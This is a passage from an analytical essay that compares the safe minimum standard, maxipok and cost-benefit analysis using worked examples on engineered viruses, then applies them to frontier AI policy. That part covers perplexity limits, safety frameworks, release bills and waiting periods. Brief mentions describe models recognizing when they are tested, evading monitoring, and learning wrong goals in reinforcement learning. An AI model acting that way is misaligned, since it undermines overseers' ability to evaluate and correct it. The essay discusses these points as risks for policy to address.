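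- **Safe minimum standard:** choose the cheapest option for which *p*(*a*) ≤ *s*, where *s* is the highest acceptable probability. If even that option costs more than a limit *L*, the cost exception applies and the standard lapses.
- **Maxipok:** choose the option with the largest 1 − *p*(*a*).
- **Cost-benefit analysis:** choose the option with the smallest *c*(*a*) + *p*(*a*) · *V*, where *V* is the loss from a catastrophe in the same units as the cost.

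Stating the safe minimum standard as a probability makes it comparable with maxipok. But it loses the main advantage of the physical conditions that Ciriacy-Wantrup preferred, which is that people can often check them without knowing any probabilities.

### Three levels of control

Suppose laboratories around the world are experimenting with engineered viruses. Governments can jointly impose no controls, basic controls or strict controls. The costs are one-time and measured as shares of one year's world output.

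| | Chance of existential catastrophe this century | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 2% | Nothing |
| Basic controls | 1% | 2% of output |
| Strict controls | 0.9% | 30% of output |

The governments set the standard at a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and regard any cost above 10 percent of output as intolerable. Basic and strict controls both meet the standard, and basic controls are cheaper, so under the safe minimum standard the governments choose basic controls. Under maxipok they choose strict controls, which give a 99.1 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 99 percent for basic controls.

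In cost-benefit analysis, the choice depends on *V*, the cost of a catastrophe. Basic controls cost 0.02 years of output and remove a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, so they are worthwhile if *V* is more than 2 years of output. Moving from basic to strict controls costs another 0.28 years of output and lowers the chance by only another 0.1 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if *V* is more than 280 years of output.

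If output stays constant and the analyst discounts it at 3 percent a year, the value of all future output, *V*, is about 33 years of current output. The analyst recommends basic controls, which fits Rolfe's view that the standard and cost-benefit analysis can lead to the same result. At a discount rate of 0.3 percent, *V* rises to about 333 years and the analyst recommends strict controls, as a follower of maxipok would.

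Output is a crude measure of the loss, because people value their lives for more than what they produce. Economists who measure welfare instead can justify very large costs. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of the risk from advanced AI, considers a planner who maximizes welfare and faces a risk of around 1 percent, near the bottom of the range that AI experts give. The planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to eliminate that risk. Most of the money for strict controls, however, only reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent.

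### When every option meets the standard

Now suppose the viruses are ten times less dangerous and the costs are unchanged. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.2 percent with no controls, 0.1 percent with basic controls and 0.09 percent with strict ones.

All three options meet the standard, so the governments choose the cheapest and impose no controls. A follower of maxipok still chooses strict controls, paying an extra 28 percent of output to remove a chance of one in 10,000. With *V* at 33 years, a cost-benefit analyst chooses basic controls, which are now worthwhile whenever *V* is more than 20 years.

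Here the safe minimum standard is less cautious than cost-benefit analysis, although its defenders usually recommend it as the more cautious of the two. This happens because the formula gives no weight to any risk below 1 percent. Bishop and Scott avoid the problem by treating the standard as a constraint and continuing ordinary economic analysis within it. An analyst who compared the costs and benefits of the three acceptable options would choose basic controls.

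### When the standard costs too much

If basic controls work less well than expected and leave a risk of 1.5 percent, with the other original figures unchanged, only strict controls meet the standard. They cost three times as much as the governments can tolerate.

The standard therefore no longer applies, and it doesn't rank the three options. It would allow the governments to impose no controls, even though basic controls would remove a quarter of the risk for 2 percent of output. Maxipok still ranks all three. Its followers choose strict controls, or basic controls if voters refuse to pay for strict ones. A cost-benefit analyst would choose basic controls if *V* is between 4 and about 47 years.

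The results of the three cases are:

| | Original figures | Viruses ten times less dangerous | Basic controls leave 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe minimum standard | Basic controls | No controls | No answer |
| Maxipok | Strict controls | Strict controls | Strict controls |
| Cost-benefit analysis, *V* = 33 years | Basic controls | Basic controls | Basic controls |

### Why not call the future infinitely valuable?

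If a species or habitat had infinite value, a wildlife agency would have no reason to choose the rescue plan more likely to succeed. Colyvan, Justus and Regan (2010) argue in *The natural environment is valuable but not infinitely valuable* that this would cripple conservation. The agency would also have no reason to save a large mangrove forest rather than a small one, or to attempt a rescue rather than do nothing, as long as the species had some chance of surviving unaided.

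If avoiding catastrophe were infinitely valuable, a 98, 99 or 99.1 percent chance of avoiding it would have the same infinite expected value, and nobody would have a reason to pay for controls on the viruses. Someone following maxipok compares the probabilities, so they prefer 99.1 percent to 99 percent no matter how much the future is worth.

However, Colyvan and colleagues also object to lexical rules, in which one consideration always comes first and others only break ties. They point out that if saving two species ranks above saving one in this way, a tiny chance of saving two is better than the certainty of saving one. Maxipok avoids that result because it has only one goal, so the option with the best chance of reaching it always ranks highest. But their broader objection, that people need to be able to make sensible trade-offs, does apply to maxipok if someone follows it strictly.

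### Small differences in risk

Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, examines a rule that ranks options first by the probability of catastrophe and breaks ties by ordinary costs and benefits. If the catastrophe is human extinction, this rule implies maxipok. The tie-break is useful because maxipok alone would give no reason to prefer a version of strict controls that left the same 0.9 percent risk but cost 25 percent of output instead of 30.

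One of Stefánsson's examples is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the European laboratory CERN started up in 2008. A few critics feared it would create a black hole and end humanity. They were almost certainly wrong, but nobody could be completely sure. Under the lexical rule, CERN should have abandoned the experiment however much physicists could learn from it, unless abandoning it carried at least as much risk.

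An obvious remedy is to ignore risks below some tiny probability, which makes the rule more like a safe minimum standard. But if one more professor dissented, CERN's estimate might rise from just below that threshold to just above it, and then no benefit could justify the experiment.

The safe minimum standard has a similar jump, but the cost exception limits its size. With the standard at 1 percent, governments would have to pay up to 10 percent of output, but no more, to reduce a risk from 1.01 percent to 1 percent.

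Making the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk vague causes a different problem. Stefánsson imagines God repeatedly offering a government more national income in return for a slightly higher chance of extinction. Suppose the risk starts at 0.5 percent, and each offer adds 0.01 percentage points of risk and 0.2 percent of a year's output. If an increase this small never makes an acceptable risk unacceptable, the government accepts every offer, and after 150 of them the risk is 2 percent. But a government that considers 2 percent clearly unacceptable would rather have refused them all, so its preferences are circular. If it instead refuses to choose whenever the line is unclear, it can't act at all.

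The cost exception breaks the circle by allowing the government to keep the higher risk. Getting back from 2 percent to 1 percent would mean giving up 100 of its gains, or 20 percent of a year's output, which is more than it can tolerate. With an exact limit of 1 percent, it would have stopped after the fiftieth offer. A somewhat arbitrary line therefore seems better than a vague one for decisions that come in many small steps.

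Stefánsson presents these as theoretical difficulties and accepts that a lexical rule may still work better in practice than calculations that need figures nobody has.

### What each rule protects

A government can have separate safe minimum standards for a fishery, an aquifer and a rare frog. Maxipok protects only humanity's long-term potential, so the loss of the frog matters only if it affects that potential. In the world-government case from *Beyond Existential Risk*, a follower of maxipok accepts a permanent loss of cultural diversity to remove a small risk of extinction. A society could instead set a safe minimum standard for cultural diversity.

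Multiple standards can conflict. If farmers can save a wetland only by pumping an aquifer below its safe level, no option meets both standards, and officials need some other way to choose. Maxipok avoids such conflicts because its followers maximize only one quantity.

In *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms*, Baum and Handoh (2014) found the same difference in focus between two fields of research. Work on planetary boundaries emphasizes threats to the global environment, while work on global catastrophic risk emphasizes threats to human civilization. Researchers in both fields treat the threats they study as top priorities for humanity.

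Maxipok also works best when a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Stefánsson grants that the difference between extinction and near-extinction may be one of kind, but most harms come in degrees. In a pandemic, it would be strange to accept some economic gain in exchange for 9,999 patients in intensive care but refuse any gain in exchange for 10,000. Likewise, nothing dramatic happens when a fishery goes from 230 to 229 tonnes. This is partly why the safe minimum standard needs its cost exception.

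### How much people need to know

Followers of maxipok need to know which option is safest, but not by how much. Suppose virologists agree that strict controls are safer than basic ones, and that basic controls are safer than none, but can't put a figure on any of the risks. A follower of maxipok can still choose strict controls. A cost-benefit analyst can't make a recommendation, and neither can someone who must check each option against a 1 percent risk limit.

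The advantage disappears when experts disagree about the order. Some virologists might think strict controls would drive the work into secret laboratories and make an accident more likely. Governments could not then use maxipok to choose until somebody had estimated the size of each effect. They could still apply a physical standard, such as a rule that the viruses must never leave sealed buildings, though they would need some reason to believe the buildings were safe enough.

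### Background risk

Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe from other causes, whatever governments do about the viruses. If the risks are independent, the total is 11.8 percent with no controls, 10.9 percent with basic controls and 10.81 percent with strict ones, so the ranking under maxipok doesn't change.

The result of applying the safe minimum standard depends on what the limit covers. If it covers the total risk, no option meets it and the standard no longer applies. If it covers only the risk from the viruses, the governments still choose basic controls. The second version is more useful when nobody can remove the background risk, and it fits the idea of the standard as a rule against adding risk.

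Some people would use the background risk to set the limit. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses an "asteroid test", under which a new extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from a large asteroid impact, about one in a billion per year. That is one in 10 million per century, so even with strict controls, the risk from the viruses would be about 90,000 times the limit.

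The article rejects the reasoning behind the test, because one danger does not justify adding another that people could easily avoid. If an industry killed 10,000 people a year without their consent, the fact that far more people die of natural causes would not excuse it. This is a good objection to treating natural risk as permission to add more risk. A government could still choose the same limit for other reasons, such as that it is strict and researchers can estimate it reasonably well.

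### Who pays

The safe minimum standard lets the present generation refuse sacrifices greater than it can tolerate, but maxipok sets no such limit. Shulman and Thornley make a similar point in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* about arguments from the value of the far future, which imply that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They conclude that democratic governments can't base policy on such arguments, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports doing more to prevent catastrophes.

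Costs matter under maxipok only if they affect the risk. Suppose losing 30 percent of a year's output would cause enough unrest to add 0.2 percentage points to the chance of existential catastrophe. Strict controls would then leave a total risk of about 1.1 percent, so a follower of maxipok would choose basic controls. But if a small, powerless group could bear the whole cost without affecting the risk, maxipok would give no reason to spare it.

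The safe minimum standard handles this better, as long as governments compensate the people who lose most, or count their losses separately when deciding whether the cost is intolerable.

### When doing nothing is also irreversible

In the cases so far, refusing a dangerous activity only costs money. But the research might also produce vaccines against a natural virus that could destroy civilization. Suppose the chances of catastrophe are:

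| | Laboratory accident | Natural virus | Total, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the research | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Stop the research | 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

A follower of maxipok continues the research because the total risk is lower than if it stops. If governments apply a 1 percent limit only to the risk from accidents and can afford to stop, they stop the research and make catastrophe more likely. If they apply the limit to the total risk, neither continuing nor stopping meets it.

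The safe minimum standard works well for the condor, since leaving oil in the ground doesn't endanger another species. Its most serious weakness for decisions about humanity's survival appears when inaction can also cause a permanent loss, because governments then need to compare the risks of both choices. Bostrom built this comparison into maxipok by counting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

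### Turning one rule into the other

A cost limit makes maxipok more like the safe minimum standard. If governments choose the safest option that costs no more than 10 percent of output, they choose basic controls in all three versions of the original table. This rule gives an answer whenever at least one option falls within the limit, and it rules out the most extreme sacrifices.

But its users may spend the whole allowance on a very small reduction in risk. If an intermediate set of controls cost 10 percent of output and left a risk of 0.999 percent, they would prefer it to basic controls, even though it would cost five times as much and lower the risk by only 0.001 percentage points.

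Safety engineers often use a different limit, based on the cost of each improvement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), an article about assessing the safety of frontier AI, notes that those responsible for a system may accept a remaining risk if the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the improvement. With the original figures, basic controls cost 2 percent of output per percentage point of risk removed. Going from basic to strict controls costs the equivalent of 280 percent of output per percentage point, 140 times as much, so an engineer might well stop at basic controls.

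The article also notes that the severity of an existential catastrophe can appear infinite. If engineers treated it as infinite, no cost would be disproportionate, so this limit works only if they give the catastrophe a finite value.

Conversely, governments could try to imitate maxipok by lowering the acceptable probability to 0.9 percent and dropping the cost exception. They would then choose strict controls both with the original figures and when basic controls leave a risk of 1.5 percent. But they would impose no controls if the viruses were ten times less dangerous, because the risk under every option would be below 0.9 percent. Governments can always find a limit that matches maxipok for one set of options, but no fixed limit above zero matches it for every set.

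A better hybrid keeps the safe minimum standard but adds a fallback for when it lapses. Governments choose the cheapest option that meets the standard, and if that costs too much, they choose the safest option they can afford. The three versions now look like this:

| | Original figures | Viruses ten times less dangerous | Basic controls leave 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxipok with a 10% cost limit | Basic controls | Basic controls | Basic controls |
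| Limit of 0.9% and no cost exception | Strict controls | No controls | Strict controls |
| Safe minimum standard with fallback | Basic controls | No controls | Basic controls |

*A Welfare Economic Approach to Planetary Boundaries* proposes a single theory covering both cost-benefit analysis and the search for the cheapest way to stay within a limit. The two are also closely linked in this example, because a limit on risk implies a value for what it protects. A cost-benefit analyst who set *V* between 4 and 20 years of output would make the same three choices as a government following the safe minimum standard with its fallback. That is a very low value for humanity's whole future, which suggests that a limit of 1 percent is much too loose for existential catastrophe. If governments lowered the limit to 0.1 percent and kept the fallback, they would choose basic controls in all three versions,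 as the analyst did with *V* at 33 years.

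## A safe minimum standard for frontier AI

Neither Ciriacy-Wantrup nor Bishop wrote about AI. Applying the safe minimum standard to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, means inferring what each part of it would become. One possible translation, with the lake from the earlier example for comparison, is this:

| Part of the standard | In the lake | In frontier AI |
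|---|---|---|
| Resource | The fish stock | People's ability to understand, correct and stop AI systems |
| Irreversible loss | The stock cannot recover at an acceptable cost | People cannot regain control at an acceptable cost |
| Critical zone | Between about 160 and 230 tonnes | Capabilities at which present safeguards may or may not be enough |
| Form of the standard | A minimum stock, or rules about nets and seasons | A limit on some measure of capability, or required tests, security and waiting periods |
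| Burden of proof | On people who want to catch more | On the company that wants a more capable model |
| Cost exception | A closure that society cannot bear | A delay that society cannot bear |

The choice of resource is the most debatable step. Someone worried mainly about bioterrorism might choose safety from engineered diseases instead. But AI companies describe the problem in similar terms. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman give human control as the reason to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people.

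Control is renewable in the sense that researchers can find better ways to monitor models. The standard would therefore apply to the gap between what models can do and what people can oversee, and the permitted level of capability could rise over time. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman made the same point, saying the limits could increase as confidence in safety measures grew.

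The distinction between economic and biological irreversibility also applies to frontier AI. A company can withdraw a model while the weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are only on its own servers. Withdrawing the model costs more if hospitals and banks depend on it. Once somebody steals or publishes the weights, no amount of money will recover every copy.

### Can anyone locate the critical zone?

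Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds at which they would need stronger safeguards. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such thresholds. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm, such as a biological attack, much easier to follow. OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could open up new routes to severe harm, for instance by fully automating AI research. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development as well, because such a model could do damage before its release.

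Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its 2025 framework provides for early-warning tests that trigger an alert if a model might reach one of these levels before the next round of testing. The alert works like the upper edge of Ciriacy-Wantrup's critical zone, because staff are supposed to act before the model reaches the dangerous level.

Anthropic had to make a decision in such a zone in May 2025. Its staff could not rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, would substantially help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. They had not established that it would, but they applied the stricter safeguards, as a manager following the safe minimum standard would have done.

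All of this relies on tests that can detect when a model is close to a threshold, and testing is getting harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the length of software task a model can complete half the time is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer that tested its models every three months should expect this length to grow by almost 80 percent between tests, so its safety margin would have to be at least that wide.

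Developers also don't know which capabilities to test for. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies should track how well their models predict text. He expects further improvement on this measure to bring transformative new capabilities, but says he doesn't know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today". He also expects models to get better at recognizing when they are being tested, and the main methods of checking their goals to become less reliable. A biologist would face the same problem if nets caught fewer fish as the stock approached the danger point, and she couldn't tell whether the missing fish were gone or hiding.

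After Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). If he is right, a company can measure its models' progress without knowing how close they are to being dangerous.

The best evidence of a safe region may be experience. Millions of people have used some older models for years without a catastrophe, which is stronger evidence than a month with a new model because a danger can take time to appear. By this test a safe region exists, but it is well behind the frontier, and staying inside it would require a long pause. Nobody has shown that a region near the frontier is equally safe.

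Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). Because these estimates are so far apart, the critical zone is much wider than the one in the lake.

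### One number or a set of practices

Companies train a frontier model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards it for useful work such as solving problems and writing code.

Perplexity measures the result of the first stage. A model works through a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Perplexity is low if the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that did come next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. The natural logarithm of perplexity, about 0.69 in this example, is called the log-perplexity or pretraining loss.

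Pachocki expects the next transformative capabilities at log-perplexities of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's own test text. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which companies would promise not to cross until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. His proposal is close to a safe minimum standard with a numerical limit, although he did not specify the number or settle on a milestone.

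The number has some advantages. A company can obtain it before the second stage of training, when the model is not yet a finished product, and it means the same whether people or AI systems did the research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the number is an excellent research tool and helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He was replying to Pachocki, and he published Anthropic's own scores in return.

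But a limit of this kind would have to work quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's scores for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Models would have taken almost 11 months to pass through Pachocki's window of 0.02 at the old rate, but would take about seven weeks at the new one, which leaves little time to notice that a model has entered the window and agree on a response.

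Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's internal scores for overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
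| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on training loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 sooner than o3, even though o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

A limit based on one source of AI progress may work one year and fail the next. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were basing their AI laws on the assumption that progress came from ever larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. Pretraining then began to improve quickly again in 2026.

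Kaplan also thinks a developer could cheat by changing its training so that the model scored worse on the test text but was no weaker in use. The developer would then avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. Even honest companies would have trouble comparing their scores. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.4, but one company splits the word into two tokens and the other into four. The loss per token is 0.7 for the first and 0.35 for the second. OpenAI's staff replied that this was not hard to correct for, which seems true, but each correction is another thing the companies could argue about.

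His third objection is that if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk that a model will learn to pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and found evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents involving its models. A badly chosen limit could therefore make AI more dangerous, much as a limit on the number of fishing boats can encourage owners to build bigger ones.

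These are strong objections to limiting perplexity alone, but Pachocki had not proposed that. Kaplan himself wants to keep perplexity and add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives, unless a company sabotages its own score. The two companies seem to disagree more about how much to rely on perplexity than about whether it is useful.

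Ciriacy-Wantrup preferred standards in the form of practices when a single number could not describe the resource, and the same argument applies to frontier AI. Amodei proposes legislation that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. Officials could check that a company had followed these practices without knowing exactly where the danger begins.

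Practices are also hard to define. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Officials would then have to decide which work counts. The simplest definition would count all of a company's work, but then companies could not use computing power beyond the limit for safety research. Westover and Sheffield accept a fuzzy boundary, would rather count too much than too little, and disregard work that takes very little computing power.

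Following the required practices doesn't guarantee safety either. A company could complete every required test and still train a model that nobody could control. It is probably most sensible to require the practices all the time and to use perplexity and other measures as warning signs that trigger stricter practices.

### Approval before release or proof of danger

Under the safe minimum standard, a company would have to show either that releasing a more capable model would not endanger human control or that holding it back would cause society intolerable losses. Two American proposals assign the burden of proof differently. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Under a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only by showing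 a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Neither proposal was law in early December 2026.

The MONITOR Act comes closer to the safe minimum standard than Anthropic's bill does, because a model stays unreleased until somebody approves it. Under Anthropic's bill, a company could release a model whenever the evidence was inconclusive, and with present tests the evidence often would be.

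The word "imminent" makes the standard even harder to meet. Suppose experts see a 2 percent chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe within five years. Many people would consider that risk unacceptable, but a government lawyer would struggle to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. The company would also hold much of the evidence, so the government probably could not make its case without evaluators inside the company.

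Anthropic's approach still has some merit. A court protects companies against officials who act arbitrarily or favour a competitor, and an agency that demanded proof of safety could refuse every model. But Congress could separate the burden of proof from the standard of proof, as Seidl and Tisdell did for conservation. The company would have to make the case for release, but its evidence would only need to be reasonably strong.

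Amodei's November essay sets a lower standard than the bill did. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he says the government should be able to block models that "present an unacceptable risk to the public", through a well-defined administrative process. Bishop also used the word "unacceptable" about costs, and it leaves officials just as much to decide here. Lifland supports giving the government this power. He expects disputed judgements because risk assessment is poor, but thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

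Approval before release may also come too late. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for four months to help design the next one before applying to release it. If the danger is that AI will improve itself faster than people can follow, much of the damage could happen during those four months. Amodei's proposal covers this case because it would let the government block training and internal use as well as commercial release.

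### What cost would be intolerable?

Bishop asked what cost society could tolerate. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks the cost-benefit question of what cost is worth paying, but his answers give a sense of the amounts involved. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the covid pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's output to deal with a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3 percent of them. Many experts think advanced AI is at least as dangerous.

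American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. At that price, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person of about $85,000. Jones then has to allow for the fact that spending may not remove the risk. His main case assumes the following:

- Without any spending, there is a 1 percent chance that AI will kill everyone, and this happens, if at all, after ten years.
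- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending the equivalent of one full year's output would remove half of the removable part.
- People care only about their own lives and place no value on future generations.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years. The total comes to about 1.6 years of output and removes two-thirds of the removable risk, so the chance of extinction falls from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

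| Assumption | Best spending, share of yearly output |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| People also value one future generation the size of the present one | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random, letting the initial risk vary between zero and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output, but in a third of the runs it was zero. In most of those runs, the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. If the initial risk in the main case were 0.1 percent, for example, the best policy would be to spend nothing.

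We can't tell from these figures when people would invoke the cost exception. A country might refuse to pay 15.8 percent even if that were optimal in the model, and the covid comparison is weak evidence that people would bear such a cost for ten years, because the pandemic was much shorter. But if a selfish generation could sensibly spend 8 percent of its output on AI safety, a government would find it hard to call a much smaller cost intolerable, provided that the spending was effective.

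Jones had earlier asked how much risk people should accept in return for faster growth, and his results there favoured caution less. In a simple version of his 2024 model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, but each year of development carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Society should continue developing AI as long as the extra consumption is worth more than the risk to life. That holds until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a tenth of a year's consumption then equals a hundredth of the value of a year of life.

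Jones supposes that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption today, and that the ratio rises as people get richer. How fast it rises depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption fades. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, society should continue for 40 years and accept a total risk of about 33 percent. If the benefit fades faster, so that even unlimited wealth could add only a limited amount to well-being, society should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of around 4 percent.

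The answer changes again if AI lets people live longer, because they then risk their lives for more life as well as more goods. Suppose a person expects to live another 40 years, and AI would make it 80. If only expected years of life count, that person should accept any risk of death below 50 percent. Jones found that fairly large risks could then be worth taking. Someone applying the safe minimum standard could object that the calculation leaves out people not yet born, who would lose their chance to exist and gain nothing from the longer lives of people today.

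### The delays of 2026

Actual delays have been far shorter than these models might justify. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. His explanation, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), was that the company had decided the next generation of models needed better alignment, so that their aims match what people intend, and better protection against theft of the weights. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

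Amodei also proposed an industry-wide waiting period. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. The waiting period is a practice, but officials would still need some measure of capability to decide which models were "significantly" more capable.

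The AI Futures Project estimated what these measures would achieve. Lifland reports two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work:

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

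The assumption that the longer wait applies to every small improvement in a model is generous. The figures are medians with large uncertainty.

Postponing the training run has a much smaller effect. Lifland's group estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the postponement, so the next run starts from a better position. A waiting period slows that research directly each time a new model is developed.

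Six weeks is a large sacrifice for Anthropic because, as Amodei notes, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The loss to society from a postponement of two or three days would be very small by any reasonable version of Bishop's test. The postponement itself would also give little protection. Its value depends mainly on whether Anthropic's staff make the weights harder to steal and the next model easier to trust in that time, which the forecasters' figure doesn't measure.

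### The case against a limit

The condor's protectors gave up oil that somebody could still extract later, but people who slow down AI may delay medical treatments until after some patients have died. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

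Suppose that AI would eventually prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of all deaths, and that a waiting period delayed this by two months. More than 3 million people would die who could have lived. To save as many lives on average, the wait would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by about 0.04 percentage points. That is possible if the risk is 1 percent or more, but defenders of a limit need some reason to think that the wait would achieve it. They can't assume that delay is harmless, as Bishop nearly could with the oil.

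Limits could also fail because rivals ignore them. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American developers stopped for two years, others would probably still build models with the capabilities the Americans feared. The American limit would work like a catch limit that only half the boats on a lake observed. The prospect of rivals continuing is Amodei's main reason for calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and it is why a delay has to be judged by its effect on total risk.

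Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same lead. The lead is too short for the slowdown he considers necessary, so he thinks the United States should pause as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, he would have development resume as slowly as the race allowed. Amodei also wants a safety agreement with China, but without pausing first. Nobody has tested either strategy. The objection about rivals is strong against a long limit on a few companies, but much weaker against a 60-day wait that leaves most of the lead intact.

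Competition has already affected the companies' frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause amounts to a cost exception that a competitor can trigger. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models until adequate safeguards were ready, and Kaplan said it made little sense to keep such a promise alone while competitors raced ahead.

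The people who use that exception also stand to gain from it. An AI company that delays a model loses revenue, while nearly all the people the delay protects are strangers. Suppose a delay would cost a company $5 billion and reduce the chance of human extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point. If each life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth about $340 billion to Americans alone. The company could sincerely find the delay intolerable even though the benefit to society far exceeds the cost. Jones points out more generally that companies' decisions impose huge costs on others, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research.

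A public body would not have this conflict, but it could make other mistakes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares lawmakers to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello, and a capability limit written into law could be out of date before it took effect. Limits could also protect the companies that helped to write them, because a small developer may be unable to afford the evaluators and tests that a large one can. That would weaken competition, which Altman and Brockman themselves say helps prevent a concentration of power. A government could reduce both problems by applying the rules only to the most capable models and letting an agency revise the thresholds without a new law.

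## Maxipok and the timing of frontier AI

Someone who follows maxipok sets no fixed limit on how capable an AI model may be. They judge a delay in frontier AI only by whether it lowers the total probability of existential catastrophe, from AI and from everything else. Deaths that earlier AI might have prevented count only if they affect that total.

### When to stop waiting

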